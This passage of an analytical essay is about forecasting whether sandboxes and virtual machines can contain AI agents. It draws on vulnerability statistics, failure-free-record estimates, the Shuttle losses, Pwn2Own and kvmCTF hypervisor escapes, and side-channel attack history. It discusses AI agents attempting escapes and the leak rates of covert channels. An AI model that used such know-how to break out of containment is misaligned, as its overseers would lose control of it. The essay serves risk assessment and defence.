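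AI tools probably explain much of the later rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of discovery. Serious flaws increased too, with notable organisations disclosing about 1,300 of high or critical severity in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model (Emberson, *Disclosed CVEs*, 2026). But APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that organisations were also clearing backlogs and that many open-source projects were getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. It is hard to say how much of the increase each cause explains.

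FIRST had allowed for a surprise by giving a wide 90 percent interval, from 30,012 to 117,673, or about half the median to about twice it. Its 2025 range had extended only about 10 percent either way. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) also quotes FIRST's warning that 70,000 to 100,000 flaws were "entirely possible". In mid-November the count was still inside the interval. To pass the upper bound before the end of the year, it would need to grow by about 420 a day, compared with an average of about 308 a day up to that point. The wide interval was a good decision, but it made the forecast less useful, because a company can't do much staff planning with a range of 30,000 to 118,000.

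Even an accurate total would be little help in judging containment. The most common type of flaw in 2024, with 6,263 entries, was cross-site scripting, a weakness in web pages that has little to do with confining a program. Leverett and colleagues found rarer kinds of flaw harder to predict, and products with no previous entries especially hard. The number of attacks also doesn't closely track the number of flaws. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase in the monthly rate of about two thirds, while the number of disclosures more than doubled. The yearly forecasts show that people can predict the overall number of flaws, but assessing a particular sandbox requires evidence about that sandbox.

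### Estimating what the tests have missed

Testing can provide some of that evidence. The students who judged why a car wouldn't start had to guess the share of "all other problems", but software testers can calculate something similar from their test results.

The method comes from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who worked together on German codes during the Second World War. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen tests of a program reveal various flaws, and 15 of those flaws turned up in exactly one test each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new flaw is

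flaws seen exactly once / number of tests = 15/1,000 = 1.5 percent

The reason is that any of the 1,000 tests could have come last, and the last test would have revealed something new only if it hit a flaw that no other test hit. Fifteen of the tests did that (assuming that none of them hit two such flaws), so a last test reveals something new about 15 times in 1,000.

The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this to software testing in *STADS* (2018). He compares a tester to an ecologist who catches insects and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Most tests of a good program reveal no flaws, so Böhme also counts other things as species, such as the parts of the program that a test reaches. If every new flaw shows up as new behaviour, the chance of finding a new flaw is at most the chance of seeing new behaviour.

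This gives a size for the catch-all without anyone listing what is in it, but it does not give the number of flaws. The 1.5 percent might consist of 15 flaws that each turn up in one test in 1,000, or 15,000 flaws that each turn up in one test in a million. In either case, the tester's next thousand tests would find about 15 new flaws, or somewhat fewer if the first finds leave few others to discover. But a program with 15,000 flaws has a thousand times as many for somebody else to find.

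The estimate also assumes that the next test comes from the same source as the earlier ones. An ecologist who sets traps only in daylight can estimate the chance that the next daytime trap will hold a new species, but learns almost nothing about species active at night. Similarly, a flaw that random tests would hit once in a billion tries may be obvious to someone who reads the code, and an attacker has every reason to look where the tester did not. The 1.5 percent therefore applies only to the tester's next test, and an attacker's chance of finding a new flaw could be far higher.

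The same difficulty arises when the testing tool itself learns from earlier tests. Many tools keep the inputs that produced interesting results and try variations of them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that the ordinary estimates substantially understate the risk for such tools, so an engineer who relied on those estimates might stop testing far too early. An AI agent that changes its approach after each failure is presumably even less like a series of random tests.

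Leverett and colleagues mention another way to estimate unseen flaws, in which one team finds flaws without fixing them and a second team then searches the same program. Suppose the first team finds 20, the second finds 25, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 50. Together the teams have found 35, which leaves about 15. But if both teams look in the same easy places, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. With 16 in common, it falls to about 31, only two more than the 29 they have found. A second team is therefore most useful if it works very differently from the first.

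### Whether flaws run out

If finding and fixing flaws left fewer of them, a barrier that people had attacked and repaired for years would be safer than a new one. In the 2000s, researchers disagreed about whether the number of remaining flaws does fall in this way.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla examined records of published software flaws. He could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If so, each repair removes such a small share of the flaws that the software hardly improves. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it before everyone has installed the repair, so Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws was doing much good.

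Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Their *Milk or Wine* (2006) covers 7.5 years and 15 versions, and separates the code present at the start from the code added later. They found that 61 percent of the lines in the latest version were original and unaltered, and that 62 percent of the reported flaws had been there from the start. They also found strong statistical evidence that people reported these original flaws less often over time. However, the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, so the supply was shrinking slowly.

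This is fairly good evidence against a constant rate, at least for old code in one carefully maintained system. The whole system was not necessarily becoming safer, because new code brings new flaws. A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking, or that those looking have found everything their methods can find.

Firefox's record suggests that the last possibility is important. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in version 148, and that a newer model then found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150. People had been searching Firefox for many years, and someone who had watched the reports decline could reasonably have thought that few flaws were left. But the flaws that run out are mostly those that a particular kind of searcher can find. A long quiet period is therefore good evidence that a barrier will hold against the people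 who have been attacking it, but weaker evidence that it will hold against something that searches better.

### Short records without a failure

Often there are no failures to count. A company may have run an AI agent in a sandbox 1,000 times without it escaping, and want to know how strong that is as evidence that it won't escape in future.

If the chance of an escape on each run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would produce such a record at least 5 percent of the time is close to 3/n, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound. For 1,000 clean runs, this bound is 0.3 percent. The true chance may be much lower, but the record alone can't show that.

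Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a single estimate instead of a limit. After s failures in n trials, the chance that the next trial fails is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. After 1,000 clean runs, the rule puts the chance that the next run fails at 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. With no trials at all it gives 50 percent, because Laplace assumed that every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely at the start. That is too pessimistic for a well-built barrier, so the rule is best for someone who knows nothing beyond the record.

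Both results imply a low risk of escape on one run but a high risk over many. If the chance per run is 0.3 percent, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000 runs. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m runs are clean after n clean runs, so after 1,000 clean runs, the chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000 is still about 50 percent. A company that wants to be confident about its next 1,000 runs needs a clean record much longer than 1,000 runs, or some other reason for confidence, such as a proof.

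Both rules also assume that the trials are alike. A thousand clean runs with last year's model are evidence about last year's model.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle provides a test of these methods outside computing. On 28 January 1986, on the 25th Shuttle flight, Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and his appendix to its report discussed how reliable NASA had thought the Shuttle was.

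Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The range safety officer made another estimate from the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of those failures were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, engineers might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk per flight.

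NASA officials replied that these figures were for unmanned rockets, and that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". But the record of crewed flights could not support their number either. From Mercury through the 1975 joint flight with the Soviet Union, the United States flew 31 crewed missions into space without losing a crew in flight. Adding the 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger makes 55. The 3/n bound is then about 5 percent, and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 57. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

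After Feynman wrote, the Shuttle flew another 110 times, and NASA lost one more orbiter, Columbia, in 2003. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the expected number of losses in 110 flights was 1.1. By the managers' figure, the chance of any loss in those flights was only about 1 in 900, and the chance of two or more losses in the programme's 135 flights was about one in a million.

Challenger was lost because a seal in one of its boosters leaked, and Columbia because foam broke off its fuel tank and damaged its wing. Feynman's appendix discusses the boosters, the engines and the computers but does not warn about foam. Someone who accepted the 1 in 100 estimate in 1986 would have been roughly right about the failure rate of the remaining flights without knowing how the next Shuttle would be lost.

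The estimate for the boosters alone was less accurate. The programme flew 270 of them and one failed disastrously, while a failure rate of 1 in 50 would have meant about five failures. A rate of 1 in 100 is compatible with the result, since it would mean 2.7 failures on average, with one or none about a quarter of the time. NASA also redesigned the faulty joint after Challenger, so the later boosters were probably safer than the ones in the forecast.

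Even 135 Shuttle flights can settle little about how likely the main engines were to fail. Feynman reports that an engineer at the manufacturer put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. No engine failure ever destroyed a Shuttle. That result is likely if either of the first two estimates is right, and would happen about a quarter of the time if the chance were 1 in 100.

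A count of losses also leaves out near misses. Hot gas had damaged booster seals on earlier shuttle flights, and managers took the safe landings as a sign that the damage was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Someone keeping a record of clean sandbox runs should likewise count the runs in which an agent got partway out.

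### Choosing the past cases

The officials and the range safety officer disagreed about which past flights were relevant. This is an example of the reference class problem, which arises because any new case belongs to many classes, and these can have very different failure rates. The Shuttle was a rocket, a mature rocket, a crewed spacecraft and a reusable winged vehicle, and nothing else like it had ever been in regular service.

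Every new case differs from the old ones, so the officials needed to show that the difference they cited affected the causes of failure. Carrying a crew does not change how solid fuel burns or how a seal behaves in the cold. It may make people inspect the parts more carefully, and Feynman allowed for that when he lowered his estimate of the failure rate from 1 in 50 to below 1 in 100. But nothing suggested that inspection could make a rocket a thousand times safer. The older rockets were a good reference class because they shared the Shuttle's main dangers and there were thousands of them, including many that had flown successfully.

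The 2026 vulnerability forecast had the opposite problem. The earlier years looked like an excellent reference class because the list was the same and the institutions were much the same, but the searchers changed, and that affected the count being forecast. FIRST's wide interval partly made up for this, but its median was still much too low.

An AI system that tries to escape is more like the second case. Most people who attacked sandboxes in the past had limited time, got tired and risked prison. A capable AI agent might make thousands of attempts in a day, so past yearly escape rates probably underestimate how often it would escape. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, which lowers the rate. The past record can't show which effect will be larger, because it contains few cases of either.

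Adding more old cases doesn't solve this. A rate based on every sandbox ever built is precise but may not apply to the system in question, and counting only attempts by the latest models makes the cases more relevant but leaves very few of them. A sensible compromise is to start from the larger class, adjust for the differences that plausibly affect the outcome, and widen the interval for differences whose effect is unknown.

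The adjustment requires some causal knowledge. Feynman could defend using old rockets as evidence about the Shuttle because he knew roughly why rockets fail, though he did not know how the next Shuttle would fail. A containment forecaster likewise needs an account of why barriers fail and how the new attacker differs from the old ones.

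## Virtual machine escapes in contests and in real attacks

NASA had a record of 135 Shuttle flights. The closest public equivalent for hypervisors is the results of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that has offered prizes for VM escapes since 2016. These results are good evidence that several widely used hypervisors could be defeated, but they don't reliably indicate how often that will happen.

### Before the prizes

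In the early 1970s IBM began selling VM/370, a hypervisor for its mainframes. Teams that set out to break into ordinary commercial operating systems had succeeded every time, but on VM/370 a hostile program would have to get past its own operating system and then past the hypervisor. *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity* (Donovan and Madnick, 1975) compared the security of this three-level structure with that of the usual two-level one. The extra level helps most if the two barriers fail independently, as in the earlier calculation with three layers.

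*Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976) describes how a team at IBM methodically searched one version of VM/370 for design flaws. The team found some, and concluded that the system's relative simplicity had protected it best. So this kind of failure was on record forty years before anyone offered a contest prize for it, and so was a reason to expect simple hypervisors to be more secure than complicated ones.

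Public escapes from hypervisors for ordinary PCs and servers came much later. In 2007 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, tested several of these products and reported that none withstood the tests. In 2009 Kostya Kortchinsky, of the security company Immunity, demonstrated a working escape from VMware Workstation, which runs virtual machines on a desktop computer. After that, it took no special insight to predict that some hypervisor would have a serious flaw, but it was harder to predict which ones would fail and when.

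### The contest record

The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs the Pwn2Own contest. It buys software flaws from the people who find them and reports the flaws to the software's makers. The contest's virtualization category is for VM escapes. The 2026 rules require contestants to register for each target about a week in advance and to use flaws that the maker does not know about. Contestants have three tries of ten minutes each.

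In 2016, the Pwn2Own contest offered its first prize for a virtual machine escape, $75,000 for escaping VMware Workstation (SecurityWeek, 2016). Nobody tried for it (eWeek, *Pwn2own Day 1 Exploits*, 2016). The organisers raised the prize to $100,000 the following year, and two teams won (IBTimes UK, *VMWare virtual machine finally hacked at Pwn2Own 2017 security conference*, 2017).

One of them, from the Chinese company 360 Security, started from a web browser inside the virtual machine and earned $105,000. Childs (2017) reports in *The Results*, the organiser's own account, that the demonstration took only 90 seconds but that the team would not say how long the research had taken. Smartcard evaluators make the same distinction between finding an attack and repeating it. A forecaster who wants to know how soon a new attacker might get out needs the research time, but the contest publishes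 only the demonstration time.

VMware's ESXi is a more important target than Workstation because it runs directly on servers and companies use it to host many virtual machines at once. It had been on Pwn2Own's list of targets since about 2019. The prize for an ESXi escape was $150,000 in 2025 (Zero Day Initiative, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*) and again in 2026 (Childs, 2026). *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) also reports that the 2025 contest produced the first ESXi escapes in Pwn2Own's history.

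Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs, a security company in Singapore, achieved the first and won the full prize. The second, on the last day, earned $112,500. It relied on two flaws, one of which had already appeared in an earlier entry (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). In 2026 Thach won again, this time with a $50,000 bonus for also reaching another virtual machine on the same server. Another contestant, Giuseppe Calì, could not get an ESXi escape working in the time allowed.

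The table covers 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2024 to 2026, but leaves out some products in some years. It counts an attempt only if the contestant went through with it. A plus sign means there may have been more that year.

| Year | Product | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Prize |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2016 | VMware Workstation | 0 | 0 | 0 | $75,000, unclaimed |
| 2017 | VMware Workstation | 2 | 2 | 0 | $105,000 and $100,000 |
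| 2017 | Microsoft Hyper-V | 0 | 0 | 0 | unclaimed |
| 2019 | Oracle VirtualBox | 2+ | 2+ | 0+ | $35,000 each |
| 2019 | VMware Workstation | 1+ | 1+ | 0+ | $70,000 |
| 2020 | Oracle VirtualBox | 1 | 1 | 0 | $40,000 |
| 2020 | VMware Workstation | 1 | 0 | 1 | unclaimed |
| 2024 | VMware Workstation | 1+ | 1+ | 0+ | $30,000 |
| 2024 | Oracle VirtualBox | 1+ | 1+ | 0+ | $20,000 |
| 2025 | VMware ESXi | 2 | 2 | 0 | $150,000 and $112,500 |
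| 2025 | VMware Workstation | 1+ | 1+ | 0+ | $80,000 |
| 2026 | VMware ESXi | 2 | 1 | 1 | $200,000 |
| 2026 | Microsoft Hyper-V | 0 | 0 | 0 | $250,000, unclaimed |
| 2026 | KVM | 0 | 0 | 0 | $50,000, unclaimed |

The prize amounts are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because later winners against the same target get less than the first, and the organiser can cut a prize if the maker already knew about a flaw. The $30,000 prize for Workstation in 2024 was for an entry that included one flaw the maker already knew about (Childs, 2024, *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024*).

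### Teams that already have something

Contest teams escaped ESXi in three of their four attempts in 2025 and 2026. Teams rarely register unless they already have a working exploit, so this 75 percent success rate is not a good estimate of an expert team's chance of escaping ESXi.

Even the success rate among contestants depends on which entries one counts. *Pwn2Own 2017* (Gorenc, 2017) reports 19 successes and three failures across all categories, a success rate of 86 percent. Five more entries withdrew during the contest and the organisers disqualified two, and including those lowers the rate to 66 percent. Other contestants had pulled out before it began, because software makers released fixes the day before and the entries no longer worked. The schedule in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) listed 49 entries. Eight failed and at least three withdrew, so at most 38 of the 46 that went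 ahead succeeded, or 83 percent.

Nobody collects data on how many teams looked for an escape, found none and did not enter the contest. Suppose 50 teams each spend three months on a hypervisor, three find an escape and enter, and two of those succeed on stage. The contest's success rate is 67 percent, while the rate among all teams that tried to break the hypervisor is 4 percent. Only the second rate is a useful measure of how hard the hypervisor is to defeat.

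The three-try rule also raises the success rate. An escape that works one time in three will work at least once in three independent tries about 70 percent of the time. In 2020 a contestant needed all three tries to escape from VirtualBox (Childs, 2020, *Pwn2Own Day Two*). A failed try at Pwn2Own takes up a few minutes, but in a company's data centre it might crash the host and prompt someone to investigate. An unreliable escape is therefore much less useful there, unless nobody is watching.

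Escaping a virtual machine is in some ways harder in the contest than in a real attack. The software has usually just been updated. Gorenc notes that VMware released two sets of fixes in the week before the 2017 contest, after several months without any. The rules also exclude some optional components, so a contestant who can escape only through one of those has no valid entry. A win therefore shows that somebody could defeat an updated product without using those components, and a company that installs updates late is running a weaker version.

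Installing updates promptly does not remove the problem either. Thach demonstrated the 2026 escape on 16 May, and VMware (2026) released the fix on 29 July. For those 74 days, a company could have installed every published fix and still been running a hypervisor that at least one person knew how to defeat. The contest's organiser keeps the details private in the meantime, so probably few people could have used the escape.

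### Prizes that nobody claimed

The largest virtualization prize in 2026 was $250,000 for escaping from the desktop version of Microsoft's Hyper-V. Nobody tried for it, and the only two virtualization entries on the schedule targeted ESXi. Gorenc reports that nobody attempted Hyper-V in 2017 either, and no contest in between seems to have produced a Hyper-V escape.

Hyper-V may be very secure, but nobody attempted the prize, so the contest did not test it. The 3/n bound needs at least one trial, so it does not apply here.

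A team may also have stayed out because it had sold an escape to somebody who paid more, or had kept one to use. It may have expected the maker to fix the flaw just before the contest and make months of work worthless. In 2026 some teams could not enter because the time slots had run out, and some of them reported their findings directly to the makers instead, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). SecurityWeek does not list which products they had broken, so one of them may have had a Hyper-V escape.

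An unclaimed prize can be misleading, as it was for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Pwn2Own offered $50,000 for a KVM escape in May 2026 and had no entries. But Google, which uses KVM in its cloud service, had been offering more since June 2024 in its own competition, kvmCTF. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) set the prize for a full escape at $250,000, with smaller prizes, down to $10,000, for partial results. Contestants book time on a real machine to try.

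Google's kvmCTF contest had no submissions at first, according to Dark Reading's *Google opens 250k bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor*. On 8 July 2026, two years after the launch, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google had paid the top prize, $250,000, for a flaw that had gone unnoticed in Linux for 16 years. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim says he based his kvmCTF entry on this escape, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*.

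Kim had also competed at Pwn2Own in Berlin in May, where Childs lists him as winning $5,000 for an attack on Linux in a different category. It is not clear whether he had the KVM escape by then, but if he did, he had a $200,000 incentive not to use it there.

More KVM escapes followed within months. In August Kim published another, based on a flaw that had been in Linux since 2020. According to Fikar's *Zapscape*, the flaw lets an administrator inside a virtual machine take over the whole host. The same month Vercel, which hosts other people's web software, opened a two-week public challenge to break out of its sandbox, with a $1 million reward pool. Vercel would pay only researchers who demonstrated an escape, not those who had only spotted a flaw in the code.

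On 3 October Vercel's chief executive confirmed that a researcher, Paulos Yibelo, had found a previously unknown KVM flaw through the company's sandbox bounty programme. The reported payment was $50,000 (Firerun, *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty*, 2026). The sandbox runs customers' code, including code written by AI agents, and gives each program a small virtual machine made with Firecracker, which relies on KVM. Pwn2Own had offered $100,000 for a Firecracker escape in May, but nobody entered. Linux's developers fixed a KVM escape later in October (Cimpanu, *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability*, 2026), which may have been the flaw Yibelo found.

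At least three KVM escapes became public between July and October, after a contest in May where nobody had attempted one. An unclaimed prize is some evidence that a barrier is strong, but how much depends on what else a successful attacker could have done with the discovery. In April, a forecaster might think there is a 50 percent chance that some researcher has a KVM escape, and that anyone who has one would have only a 10 percent chance of entering it at Pwn2Own, because Google pays so much more. A contest with no entries should then lower the 50 percent only to 47. For Hyper-V, where Pwn2Own's prize is much more attractive, the forecaster might start from the same 50 percent but put the chance of entering at 40 percent. The same result would then lower the estimate to about 38.

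### Escapes in real attacks

Someone who has a virtual machine escape can use it in an attack instead of a contest. On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, released fixes for three flaws in ESXi and other VMware products. Attackers were already using the flaws, which required administrator's rights inside a virtual machine and let them move into the hypervisor. SecurityWeek reported that scans had found tens of thousands of affected ESXi systems. Kaspersky's *Three VMware vulnerabilities* (2025) says that Microsoft's security researchers were apparently the first to notice the attacks, and that neither Microsoft nor Broadcom named the attacker or the victim.

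OffSeq's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure*, which relays a SecurityWeek report, estimates that the attackers' tool was probably built about a year before the fixes. That would be around March 2024, some fourteen months before anyone demonstrated an ESXi escape at Pwn2Own. If the estimate is right, the contest record in 2024 showed no successful ESXi escape even though at least one group had a working one. The same report mentions new attacks after the fixes came out, presumably against systems whose owners had not installed them.

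It is very hard to say how often virtual machine escapes happen in real attacks. Confirmed cases are few compared with the number of virtual machines in use, but they include only escapes that somebody noticed, recognised and decided to announce. A successful escape also gives the attacker control of the machine that would normally keep the records. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks using the KVM flaw that earned Google's prize at the time of publication. This is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw in the 16 years before it was made public, when nobody was looking for such attacks.

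Criminals also have little reason to use an escape when they can get into a company more easily, such as with a stolen password. The flaw needed for an escape may be worth $150,000 or more, and each use gives defenders a chance to discover it and fix it. Escapes may therefore be rare in real attacks partly because other ways in are easy. An AI program that starts inside a well-isolated virtual machine may have no stolen password to use, so forecasters can infer little about how difficult an escape would be for it from the rarity of escapes among human criminals. The program may also start with administrator's rights inside the virtual machine, if its operators gave it those rights so that it could install software.

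### What someone could have forecast in 2016

We can apply the three tests for the historical record to a simple forecast. In 2016, after nobody had tried for the Workstation prize, someone could have predicted that a contestant would escape from ESXi at Pwn2Own by the end of 2026. This forecast is narrow enough to exclude most security failures, including stolen passwords and leaks through side channels. It has a deadline but does not specify the flaw the contestant would use, and it would have come true a year and a half before that deadline.

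The forecaster would also have had decent reasons. IBM's team had found flaws in a hypervisor that was simple by modern standards, researchers had already escaped from some products, and a large prize would motivate skilled people to look for escapes. But these reasons apply equally to ESXi and Hyper-V, and a forecast that someone would escape from Hyper-V at Pwn2Own by the end of 2026 would have been wrong.

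A forecaster who gave both events an 80 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.04 for ESXi and 0.64 for Hyper-V. The average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50 percent. Nobody who gave the two events the same probability could have beaten 0.25. Doing better required a reason to think an escape from ESXi was more likely than one from Hyper-V, which means knowing something about the two products or their likely attackers.

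The general argument does better when more products are counted. By the end of 2026, contestants had escaped from Workstation, VirtualBox and ESXi at Pwn2Own and from KVM in Google's competition, but not from Hyper-V in either contest. A forecast that gave each of the five an 80 percent chance of an escape in one of the two contests would have had an average score of 0.16. That score is somewhat flattering, since 80 percent is the best possible figure when four out of five are escaped, and it is easy to choose afterwards. Still, someone who said in 2016 that contestants would win prizes for escaping from most of the leading hypervisors within about ten years would have been right, though they could not have named any of the flaws involved.

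The dates would have been much harder to get right:

| Product and contest | First offered | First escape | Wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Docker, Pwn2Own | 2024 | 2024 | none |
| VMware Workstation, Pwn2Own | 2016 | 2017 | 1 year |
| KVM, Google's kvmCTF | 2024 | 2026 | 2 years |
| VMware ESXi, Pwn2Own | about 2019 | 2025 | about 6 years |
| Microsoft Hyper-V, Pwn2Own | by 2017 | none by 2026 | at least 9 years |

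Docker runs containers, which are usually easier to escape from than virtual machines. Someone who expected ESXi to be defeated after a year, as Workstation was, would have been about five years too early. The waits also depend on the prize and on who was interested, so they don't measure only how strong each barrier was.

Whether the Hyper-V forecast should count as a mistake depends on its wording. The example forecast near the beginning, about an AI agent in a virtual machine, was void if nobody ran such an agent. A similar clause would have voided the Hyper-V forecast for 2017 and 2026, when nobody entered. This seems fairer to the forecaster, who was predicting that skilled attackers could get out, not that they would enter the contest. But it also means that critics can't cite Hyper-V as an example of a barrier that held. To find out whether Hyper-V would hold, somebody would have to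 pay several good teams to attack it for a fixed time and publish the result even if they all failed.

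## Side-channel attacks as a class foretold before its members

By 2016 several people had escaped from virtual machines, so anyone forecasting more escapes had past examples to use. The general description of side channels, however, came decades before the best-known attacks.

### Lampson's note

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a taxpayer using a firm's tax calculator. The customer wants an answer but doesn't want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data in an obvious way, such as writing it to a file the owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits of the data in the amount charged for the service.

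Lampson's last example matters most for what came later. A program that varies how hard it works changes how fast the whole computer runs, and another program on the same machine can detect the change. Lampson called this a covert channel because nobody meant the load on the computer to carry information. Such a channel may be very slow, but it can work reliably with any nonzero effect, however small.

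Complete isolation would prevent every leak, but Lampson thought it impractical because a useful program needs services from the operating system. The alternative was to find and block every channel. He doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, but he still argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible. He also suggested limiting how much the covert channels could carry, a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage.

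### Official limits on leaks

Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that closing covert channels would slow computers down unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. The US government later took a less demanding approach when the Department of Defense (1985) published criteria for grading computers that handled secret information. Makers who wanted the higher grades had to search for covert channels, and the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* explained how.

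The criteria classify a channel's capacity as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. They accept channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. They also concede that some slow channels are "deeply ingrained in the system design" and would cost too much to remove. So the officials expected approved systems to leak, and limited the rate without knowing every route.

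That limit protects large secrets better than small ones. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, while a one-terabyte file would take about 250,000 years.

### The attacks that followed

To save time, a processor often starts work before it is clear whether a program will need the result, and most of the attacks since 2018 exploit this. If the result isn't needed, the processor discards the work, but traces can remain in the cache, and timing can reveal them. Many of the attacks that *μRL* (2025) and *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describe or cite are of this kind.

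In the table, "secure enclave" means a part of a computer meant to keep data secret even from the rest of the machine. Hyper-threading is Intel's name for letting one processor core run two streams of instructions at once.

| Date | Result | What leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Paul Kocher's timing attacks | Secret keys, through how long calculations took |
| May 2005 | A warning about hyper-threading | One program's activity, to another on the same core |
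| 2006 | Cache attacks on AES | Encryption keys, through cache timing |
| January 2018 | Spectre and Meltdown | Protected memory, through cache timing |
| May 2018 | Variants 3a and 4 | More protected data, through similar signals |
| August 2018 | Foreshadow | Data from secure enclaves and other virtual machines |
| May 2019 | RIDL, Fallout and ZombieLoad | Data passing through Intel processors |
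| 2022 | Branch History Injection and Retbleed | Kernel memory, despite defences against Spectre |
| June 2022 | Hertzbleed | Secret keys, through power-related changes in speed |
| 2023 | Inception and Downfall | Protected data on AMD and Intel processors |
| May 2025 | Indirect Target Selection | Protected memory on Intel processors |
| September 2025 | VMScape | Data from the software that runs virtual machines |
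| October 2025 | TEE.Fail | Secrets from Intel's and AMD's secure enclaves |
| August 2026 | TONTOU | A Linux password file |
| August 2026 | Spectre on RISC-V chips | Linux kernel memory |
| September 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | The scrambled form of a Linux administrator's password |
| 2026 | SKYFALL | Data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors |

The 2026 results are a good test of whether the problem was fading. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that two researchers at MIT got past defences Intel and AMD had built against Spectre. According to Antipov (2026), in *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров*, their method read 5.47 bytes per second and needed 18 minutes. That is about 44 bits per second, less than half the rate classed as high in the 1985 criteria, but it was enough to get the password file.

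SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that all the major Spectre variants also work on some commercial processors in the newer RISC-V family, and that researchers read kernel memory from one of them at 338 bytes per second. That is about 27 times the 1985 threshold for a high rate. In September, Branch Target Reuse affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors, according to *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026). *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the demonstration took minutes.

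### What people expected in 2018

Many commentators on Spectre and Meltdown in 2018 expected more flaws of the same kind. In January Schneier, in *The New Way Your Computer Can Be Attacked*, called the two flaws a "harbinger". In March Microsoft offered up to $250,000 for new categories of attack, and Misner (2018), in *Speculative Execution Bounty Launch*, wrote that the company expected that research on new methods was already under way. In May Intel's Leslie Culbertson (2018), in *Addressing new research for side-channel analysis*, wrote that new categories of exploit "often follow a predictable lifecycle", which can include new derivatives of the original. Intel had therefore widened its rewards for reporting flaws.

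None of these forecasts specified which part of a processor would leak next. Intel relied on a reference class, the history of earlier kinds of exploit. Schneier's reason concerned the researchers, who now knew where to look, rather than the flaws.

Few predictions gave dates. Schneier's *Another Spectre-Like CPU Vulnerability* is a rough exception, predicting "lots more of these in the coming months" in May 2018. Foreshadow followed in August, and in November one team announced seven new attacks. The forecast was right, but a German news site had already reported that more flaws were coming, which made it easier. Three of the four catalogue numbers for the flaws published in May 2019 begin with 2018. Companies can reserve numbers in advance, so this proves little, but Intel may have known about some of those flaws when it predicted more.

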